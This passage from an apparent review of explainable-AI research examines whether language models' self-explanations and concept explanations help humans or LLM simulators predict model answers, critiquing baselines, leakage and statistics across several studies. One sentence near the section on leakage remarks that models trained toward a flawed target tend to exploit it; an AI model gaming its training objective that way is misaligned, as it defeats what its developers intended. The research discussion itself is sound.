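A study can test both without taking away anyone's knowledge. One participant who thought aloud about the plates of food suggested that the AI went by shape and colour. After the real decisions, researchers could show participants new plates without explanations and ask them to predict the AI's answers. Someone who had learned that the AI relies on shape and colour might expect it to mistake carrot sticks for sweet potato fries, but someone who had only noticed that the churros didn't match the AI's examples would have no reason to.

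## Predicting language models from their own explanations

A language model asked to explain an answer will usually reply with a clear paragraph of reasons. These explanations make it even harder than highlighted words do to tell whether a person has learned about the model. People can often answer the question themselves, and an explanation that supports one answer may convince them that it is right without teaching them anything about the model.

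Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 said it isn't. If GPT-4 had said it was, the reader's prediction would have been correct, but she could have made it from what she already knew about Morocco.

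Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warn that people find such explanations convincing although it is unclear whether the explanations describe the model's behaviour accurately. Yanda Chen's team tested this by having people rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. Different raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so random disagreement can't explain the near-zero correlation.

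### Follow-up questions

The team used a form of counterfactual simulation based on StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. Language models read each explanation and wrote ten follow-up questions whose answers a reader should be able to predict. Online workers judged that the explanations implied an answer to about 59% of these questions. The researchers dropped the rest and counted how often the implied answer matched the model's actual one. The two matched about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model wrote its reasons step by step before answering or added them afterwards.

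The workers had to follow the explanation even when it was absurd. If a model's explanation was that omnivores can use chopsticks, they were supposed to predict that it would answer "yes" for pigs, which nobody would predict from what they know about pigs. But when the explanation left something out, the workers filled the gap with their own knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object to one of the follow-up questions for this reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The explanation gave the weight of a hummingbird as two grams and a pea as one gram, and the follow-up question was whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a worker has to guess what weight the model would assign to the bill.

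No group predicted the answers without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 80%. In one check, Yanda Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. The match rate fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the workers' predictions depended on the explanations. But the workers might have scored about 80% from their own knowledge without the normal explanations, and the false justifications might have misled them.

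Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to news summaries and medical advice. Because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, the researchers split each explanation into separate points, and people checked whether those points also applied to the model's output on a new input. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of the points applied for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical advice. The people checking the points compared texts and did not have to predict anything.

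The high score for news is also easy to reach because the researchers asked for general explanations, such as that a summary should include the key event. Nearly any competent summary does this, whichever model writes it. The medical explanations linked particular symptoms to particular recommendations, so they were more informative about the model if correct, but they often failed to match its next answer.

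### Twenty-eight volunteers and a "robot"

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing no-explanation baseline. Their 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. In the first phase, participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, written either step by step or after the answer. Each time, they chose yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and briefly explained their choice. The guidelines called GPT-4 "the robot" and told participants to predict its answer, not to give their own.

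Hong and Roth started with 50 questions and produced seven follow-ups for each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one, following Yanda Chen's method. The other four changed the original question in a set way:

- **Changed condition:** an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up added that someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.
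- **Added context:** one or two relevant facts.
- **Substituted word:** a synonym or a broader term in place of a key word.
- **Changed strength:** a stronger or weaker term, as when "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The table shows how often participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly. The last column estimates the score a participant would get by always predicting the original answer, based on how often the model's answer changed in Hong and Roth's full question sets.

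| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points | Repeating the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 48% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48% |
| Changed condition | 36% | 40% | +4 | 47% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65% |
| Substituted word | 76% | 80% | +4 | 60% |
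| Changed strength | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 | 54% |

Participants did best on the three kinds of question where the answer most often stayed the same. Repeating the original answer would have worked fairly well on those questions, and it requires no knowledge of how GPT-4 reaches its answers. Participants did worst on questions about changed conditions, where they scored lower than they would have by tossing a coin. Explanations raised that score by only four points.

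Hong and Roth did not ask participants for their own answers to the follow-ups, so we can't identify the disagreement items.

### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident". But accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and participants were still wrong more than a third of the time.

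The gain in accuracy is well within sampling noise. Hong and Roth report 100 questions of each kind, or 700 predictions per phase. If we treat these as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval therefore runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each would give only 350 predictions, and the interval would then be wider still. (The seven scores with explanations also average 63.6%, not the reported 63.4%, but this makes little difference.)

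A paired analysis could be more sensitive, because participants saw the same questions in both phases. A gain of two points is 14 extra correct predictions out of 700. By the usual approximation, this gain would be significant only if no more than about 50 predictions changed between right and wrong, counting both directions. Hong and Roth don't report how many changed. Each participant also made many predictions, which adds to the uncertainty.

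Hong and Roth claim in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", but people's accuracy fell on one kind of question and stayed the same on another. Even their largest gain, six points for added context, has a margin of error of about 11 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and Roth call the human gains "modest and uneven", which fits the table better. The data are compatible with a useful effect but don't establish one.

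No group repeated the questions without explanations, so the gain would also include any benefit from a second attempt, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test. The same is true of the rise in confidence, which the guidelines may have inflated further. They described the new text as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question when it explained the original answer, so participants who believed them had good reason to feel confident.

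The "LLM judges" in the claim are two language models that made the same kind of prediction. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 31 and 15 percentage points on average. But the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. Much of the improvement came from the models declining less often. For example, one set of explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy from 49% to 69%, while the share of questions it answered rose from 59% to 80%. If we score each refusal as a coin toss instead, the accuracies become 69% and 79%, and the gain is half as large.

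### How participants made their predictions

Participants' written reasons suggest that they used several strategies. Hong and Roth present selected cases and don't count how often each strategy occurred. The guidelines had suggested some of these strategies, including "same conditions → same answer", and encouraged participants to quote the explanation, so the reasons may partly reflect what participants thought they were supposed to write.

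One strategy was to repeat the original answer when the follow-up was nearly the same question. In one case, a participant read in the explanation that the Smithsonian's National Zoo in Washington doesn't currently have harbor seals, and wrote that this further supported the answer. If the question were whether visitors can see harbor seals there, and the follow-up replaced "see" with "view", a participant would predict "no" both times with or without the explanation, so the explanation could make her more confident but not more accurate.

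Participants also looked for a statement in the explanation that they could apply to the follow-up. One explanation mentioned a government programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. The participant concluded, "So few students are guaranteed lunch at school in the US." Hong and Roth use this case to show how explanations can help, but the participant would have reached the same conclusion by treating the explanation as information about school lunches and answering the question herself. A disagreement item, like the pigs with chopsticks, would have been a better test of whether she had learned something about GPT-4.

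The same approach can mislead people when the explanation contains a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. One participant predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous" and switched to the wrong prediction. The inference is sensible, and most people would agree with it even without the explanation.

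Changed conditions were difficult for another reason. In the bowling question, GPT-4 explained that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, are awards and not bowling equipment, and would probably get damaged. The follow-up removes only the objection about shape and weight. The explanation doesn't show which objection was decisive, so readers have to judge for themselves whether modified Oscars would work. One participant's answer to a similar question, about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, reflected the explanation better than a confident guess would have. The participant wrote that the follow-up had changed conditions the explanation depended on, and that they were "not sure" what the robot would answer.

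### Borrowing another model's explanation

If an explanation describes how a particular model decides, it should help people predict that model more than it helps them predict others. Two newer studies tested this with language models, rather than people, making the predictions.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, Hong and Roth compared three small language models' own explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. The models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the models' answers, averaged over the three models.

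| Explanation of the model's original answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +13.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Feature attribution reworded by a language model | +2.1 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −0.3 |

These gains are much larger than the one for people in the January study, but the prompts in the paper's appendix don't include the passage. GPT-5-mini therefore had to predict answers about a text it couldn't see, and an explanation could help simply by supplying facts from it. For example, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. When given the step-by-step reasoning, which stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted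 that the model would treat the question as unanswerable.

Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

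They then trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without its explanations, and tested it on new questions. Step-by-step reasoning was the only type of explanation that consistently improved the imitation. Hong and Roth argue that leaked answers alone can't easily explain this. But the reasoning may also have taught the smaller model to read passages better, which would have brought its answers closer to those of any competent model.

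Mayne and colleagues ran a broader test with 18 language models, including several that are much newer than GPT-4. The models made yes/no judgements about cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each one. Five other language models then predicted the judgement on a similar case that differed in one or two features. They did this with and without the explanation, and always saw the original judgement. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

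normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, it would have gained 6 of the 20 points possible, a normalised gain of 30%.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a language model can give different answers to the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Mayne's team estimated the effect for two models by asking them each question many times. A predictor that always chose the most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

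The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had made the same judgement. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families, the replacement explanations kept about nine-tenths of the original gain.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth. The difference was statistically significant in every family, and they take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The other nine-tenths matter at least as much to someone trying to learn how a particular model decides, because they suggest that these explanations are useful mostly as reasonable accounts of why anyone might give that answer. Such an account can still be right about the model, since two models that reach the same judgement may rely on the same features, but a person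 who knows the task well could often have written it herself.

A similar control would work with human participants. Some would read GPT-4's explanation of its answer, and others would read another model's explanation of the same answer without knowing its source. If both groups predicted GPT-4's answers equally well, the benefit could not have come from anything found only in GPT-4's own explanation.

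Mayne's team also looked for explanations after which all five predictors were wrong. These made up 6% to 9% of the explanations from most of the models they list, and 13% to 15% for the two smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. The follow-up swapped the men and the women. The stated principle implies driving straight on again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so a reader who ignored the explanation and guessed that the model favoured women would have predicted both answers.

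## Language models in place of human participants

Mayne and colleagues used language models as the predictors in their study. Researchers increasingly use models in place of people because people are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal's in-person tests produced 2,166 responses to cover ten conditions. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to run more than 23,000 simulation tests of 20 predictions each, for about $7. They also argue that small details of presentation can easily distort studies with people.

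ConSim tests concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier using patterns in its internal activity, called concepts. People can't read these patterns directly, so the explanation lists the words that activate each one most. In a classifier that assigned professions to short biographies, the words for one concept were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". The explanation also gives the weight of each concept for each profession.

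The language model that stands in for a participant, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. This procedure is close to Hase and Bansal's forward test. The no-explanation baseline comes from separate runs, so no simulator benefits from a second attempt.

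Three simulators ranked the explanation methods in much the same order. But when GPT-4o-mini could see the real names of the classes, explanations made no detectable difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They also acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

### Seven prompts and four simulators

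Poché and colleagues followed up this suspicion in 2026, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used seven kinds of prompt, all of which described the task and named the classes:

| Prompt | Examples with the classifier's outputs | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | None | None |
| Examples only | 20 | None |
| Concepts only | None | Important concepts for each class |
| Concepts and examples | 20 | Important concepts for each class |
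| Full concepts | 20 | The same, plus the concepts behind each example's output |
| Feature attributions | 20 | LIME word scores for each example |
| Written reasons | 20 | A short justification of each example's output |

A small language model, rather than the classifier, wrote the reasons. They could make an output sound sensible, but they contained no information from inside the classifier about how it had reached that output.

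The four simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The texts came from six datasets of biographies, news articles, film reviews and short messages expressing emotions. Two of the datasets had 28 classes each, so the researchers picked sets of three classes that their classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. Each reported score combined 100 predictions, and the classifier was again wrong on about half the items.

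### A high score from shared errors

Simulators given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had seen no explanations and no classifier outputs, so they can't have learned anything about the classifier from the prompt.

A simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5, because the classifier is right on half of the items. To score more, it has to match some of the classifier's errors. If it matches every correct output and a share *x* of the errors, then

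0.5 + 0.5*x* = 0.7

so *x* = 0.4. This is the smallest possible share, because a simulator that missed some of the correct outputs would have to match more of the errors.

Suppose there are 100 texts and two classes, and the classifier gets 50 texts right and 50 wrong. A simulator with a score of 0.7 could be right about 80 texts and make all 20 of its mistakes on texts that the classifier also got wrong. If its mistakes were split evenly between the classifier's errors and its correct outputs, the simulator would match 40 correct outputs and ten errors, for a score of 0.5. Balancing controls how many texts the classifier gets wrong but not which ones, so it cancels out the simulator's skill only if the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

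The mistakes are likely to coincide, because a competent classifier goes wrong mostly on ambiguous texts and on texts whose official label is doubtful, and another competent reader will often get the same texts wrong. Choosing classes that are easy to confuse probably makes these shared mistakes more common.

The same problem affects tests with people. Hase and Bansal's students correctly predicted about 70% of outputs in the forward test before they saw any explanations. Although they may have learned something from the 16 examples they had studied, the simulators reached similar scores on some datasets without any examples, so a score of 70% on a balanced test is not in itself evidence of learning. Researchers could measure the effect of prior knowledge by asking a separate group of people to classify the test items knowing only the class names. If this group also matched 70% of the model's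 outputs, the students' score would be no reason to think they had learned from the examples.

### Other signs of direct task solving

Explanations added little to these scores. Qwen, Gemma and Phi averaged around 64% to 68% with every kind of prompt. Concept explanations generally added one to three points to the matching baseline. LIME scores gave a statistically significant gain only with Qwen, and the written reasons gave none with any simulator. Llama, the weakest of the four, did worse with every type of explanation.

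Predictions from any two prompts also matched on 77% to 90% of the texts on average, even when one prompt contained only class names. The additional material may still have influenced the predictions. Suppose an explanation changes 16 of 100 predictions in a test with two classes and raises the score by two points. Nine predictions must have changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so the answers as a whole would be only slightly closer to the classifier's.

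On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, simulators that saw only the class names gave the true answer more than 90% of the time. With every prompt, their predictions matched only 45% to 53% of the classifier's outputs. About half of the examples in the longer prompts showed the classifier contradicting the true label, but the simulators still classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Balancing worked on IMDB, unlike on the other datasets, because solving the task matched the classifier's outputs no more often than chance.

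Poché and colleagues also compared two sets of concepts for the dentist, physician and surgeon biographies. One method described a concept with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and listed it as evidence for "dentist". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist" and for "physician". The second description seems much less useful, yet both methods averaged 71.2%, as we would expect if the simulators paid little attention to the concepts. However, the classifier may really have treated academic words as a sign of a physician. The second description would then be the more surprising information about the classifier's rule, and the equal scores would be harder to interpret.

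The clearest gains came from texts about emotions, where the classes included anger, annoyance and neutral. These classes are hard to tell apart, and simulators without explanations did worse on them, so explanations had more room to help. A simulator may also rely more on other information when it is unsure of its own answer, as people with weak opinions did in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study.

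The simulators may only have been doing what the researchers asked. In the standard prompt, the researchers told them to assign a class to each text and never mentioned that they were imitating another classifier. The researchers therefore tried telling Qwen to reproduce a classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", and scores generally fell. Qwen may have responded by guessing at errors without knowing where they were, so this result doesn't show whether it could have learned the classifier's rule from better material.

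The researchers call their account a hypothesis and stress that the results don't prove that the simulators didn't use the explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators didn't already have. All four simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without a separate reasoning step. Larger simulators might make better use of the same explanations.

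### When "Class_0" means surgeon

ConSim addresses this problem by hiding the class names. "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0", and the simulator has to answer with one of these neutral labels. The text stays fully readable, whereas Chen, Feng and colleagues hid the features from people. A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it doesn't know which label to give. When the class names were hidden, GPT-4o-mini did clearly better with explanations than without them.

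Poché and colleagues showed that this gain can occur without any knowledge of how the classifier decides. They invented an explanation that consisted only of class names. For an output of "Class_0", it stated that the concept "surgeon" had contributed. If a new biography describes someone who replaces knees, the simulator identifies a surgeon and answers "Class_0", because the explanation paired "surgeon" with that label. It has learned how to translate its own answer into the hidden labels, but not which words the classifier relies on or when the classifier makes mistakes.

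This empty explanation beat every real method in the test. With Qwen as the simulator, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method. Some or all of that method's 11.6-point gain could also have come from translation, since a concept described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies a hidden class almost as well as the word "dentist". When the class names were visible, the empty explanation added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

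Balancing correct and wrong outputs may have made explanations that reveal the hidden labels more valuable. When half of the outputs are wrong and there are two classes, "Class_0" appears on about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so the examples give little indication of what the label means. An explanation that gives the meaning lets the simulator answer from what it already knows, which hiding the names was supposed to prevent. In a test with three classes, a simulator that knows the labels and always gives the true answer scores 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Any errors it shares with the classifier raise its score further.

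Hiding class names inside the explanations as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words would still identify the classes. Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's errors in the test, to emphasise behaviour specific to that classifier.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real methods beat it.
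- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The first recommendation has a limit. If the classifier were wrong on 75 of 100 two-class items, a simulator that knew the true answers could score 75% by always giving the opposite answer. Researchers would have to hide the proportion of errors from the simulator, or also report scores on a balanced set.

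Researchers can also ask a simulator to classify each item given only the class names, then start again with no memory of that answer, which is difficult with people. The simulator's own disagreement items are those where this unaided answer differs from the classifier's output. If the unaided answers matched 70 of 100 outputs, researchers could report how many of the other 30 the simulator predicts correctly after seeing explanations, and how many of the 70 it then gets wrong. They should ask for the unaided answer several times, because a simulator may change its answer by chance.

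### An earlier correction for leakage

Hase and colleagues had already tried to correct for leakage in 2020, also with a language model in place of a human reader. Their score gives equal weight to the average gains on leaking and non-leaking items, however many there are of each, so a method can't get a high score just by leaking more often. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the reader's accuracy rises by 35 points on those items and by 5 points on the other 20. The ordinary average gain would be 29 points, but the adjusted score is 20.

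This correction suits tests in which the reader sees an explanation of the same output she has to predict. It relies on sorting those explanations into leaking and non-leaking, so it would not catch the leak in ConSim, where the test items have no explanations. In ConSim, the meaning of the labels leaks through earlier examples, and the simulator applies it to every new text.

The adjustment also doesn't distinguish explanations that teach the reader about the model from those that teach her about the task. An explanation might supply a fact that helps her work out the true answer without stating it. If the model answers correctly, her prediction of its answer improves, which counts as a gain on a non-leaking item. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with another model's explanations is better suited to this problem.

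Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help a reader predict the output, with a penalty for leaking it. This training can improve the adjusted score, but it also makes any flaw in the training target more serious, because models tend to learn to exploit such flaws.

### Which human results language models reproduced

Even when a test with language models is well controlled, its results apply to people only if both respond to explanations in similar ways. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models that can also process images. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five had publicly available weights.

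The researchers tested only whether the models put the types of explanation in the same order as people had, not whether the scores matched. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

| Original study | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation | Models with a 95% interval above zero |
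|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from explained examples | 0.71 | 13 of 14 | 11 |
| Judging incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 | 14 of 14 | 8 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 0.76 | 14 of 14 | 13 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | 0.57 | 12 of 14 | 5 |
| Following advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 | 14 of 14 | 14 |

Models' answers matched people's best, on average, in the film study. Models, like people, said they were more likely to see a film after some explanations of the recommendation than after others. In the loan study, models were less willing to follow a plan that required larger changes, as people had been. The researchers had no human ratings for these plans, so they could compare only the general tendency.

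The language models had the most trouble with the diabetes classifier. In the original study, healthcare professionals tried to improve the classifier by changing its training data, and they did best when they saw information about both the data and the classifier. Only five language models showed reliably positive agreement with the human order of the three conditions, and one of those five got only part of the order right. Two others came closer to reversing it. The researchers examined 420 of the language models' attempts and found that 21% contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt and 16% misused the results of earlier attempts. The scores were also coarse, since a single patient changed the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

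With only three conditions, a positive correlation can easily arise by chance. Three of the six possible orders correlate positively with the human order, so a random order would do so half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Agreement across so many models is still unlikely to be pure chance, although models trained on similar data may make similar choices.

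The order of the conditions in the human results is sometimes uncertain too. In the income study, by Valerie Chen and colleagues, people did about equally well alone and with feature attributions, so a language model that reverses those two conditions hasn't missed a real difference. Kenny and colleagues treat the published order as fixed, so their intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### When a language model knows too much

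Kenny and colleagues explain with a simple inequality when a language model can score very differently from people and still rank explanations correctly. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Language models reproduced the larger differences between people's scores more often than the smaller ones. This may be because a small difference can reverse when a model outscores people by more in one condition than in another. In the original study on learning a rule, people averaged 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 59.0% without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. A model that scored 18 points higher than people with the explanations and 20 points higher without them would get 81.6% and 79.0%, in the same order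 as people's scores. If it instead scored 25 points higher without explanations, it would get 84.0% in that condition, and the order would reverse.

A language model that already does well without explanations is a poor substitute for human participants. In the version of Valerie Chen and colleagues' experiment that used biographies, the language models were so accurate that explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results and advise caution with text classification in general. Poché and colleagues used biographies from the same collection, and ConSim also tests text classification.

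The study on learning a rule is the closest of the five to a simulation test, but adapting it for language models changed the role of task knowledge. People had learned about blood alcohol, a subject on which they already had opinions. The language models were given invented data with features called X1 to X5, because they might have learned the blood alcohol formula in training. The examples also remained available to them while they answered. In the counterfactual condition they were given ten labelled cases, five original and five changed, but in the condition without explanations they were given only the original five. The extra examples may explain why they did better with counterfactuals. Eight models reproduced the human order of conditions exactly, but they may have done so for different reasons than people did.

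None of the five studies included a model whose answers people would reject, so we can't tell from them whether language models and people learn the rule behind such answers from the same explanations. The evidence on written explanations is not encouraging, since explanations in Hong and Roth's study raised language models' accuracy far more than people's, partly because the language models abstained less often. Researchers could make a more direct comparison by giving language models the last-word test that González and colleagues gave to people. A language model that ranked plain gradients above integrated gradients on that test, as people did, would be a more credible substitute for people in tests of whether explanations reveal an unexpected rule.
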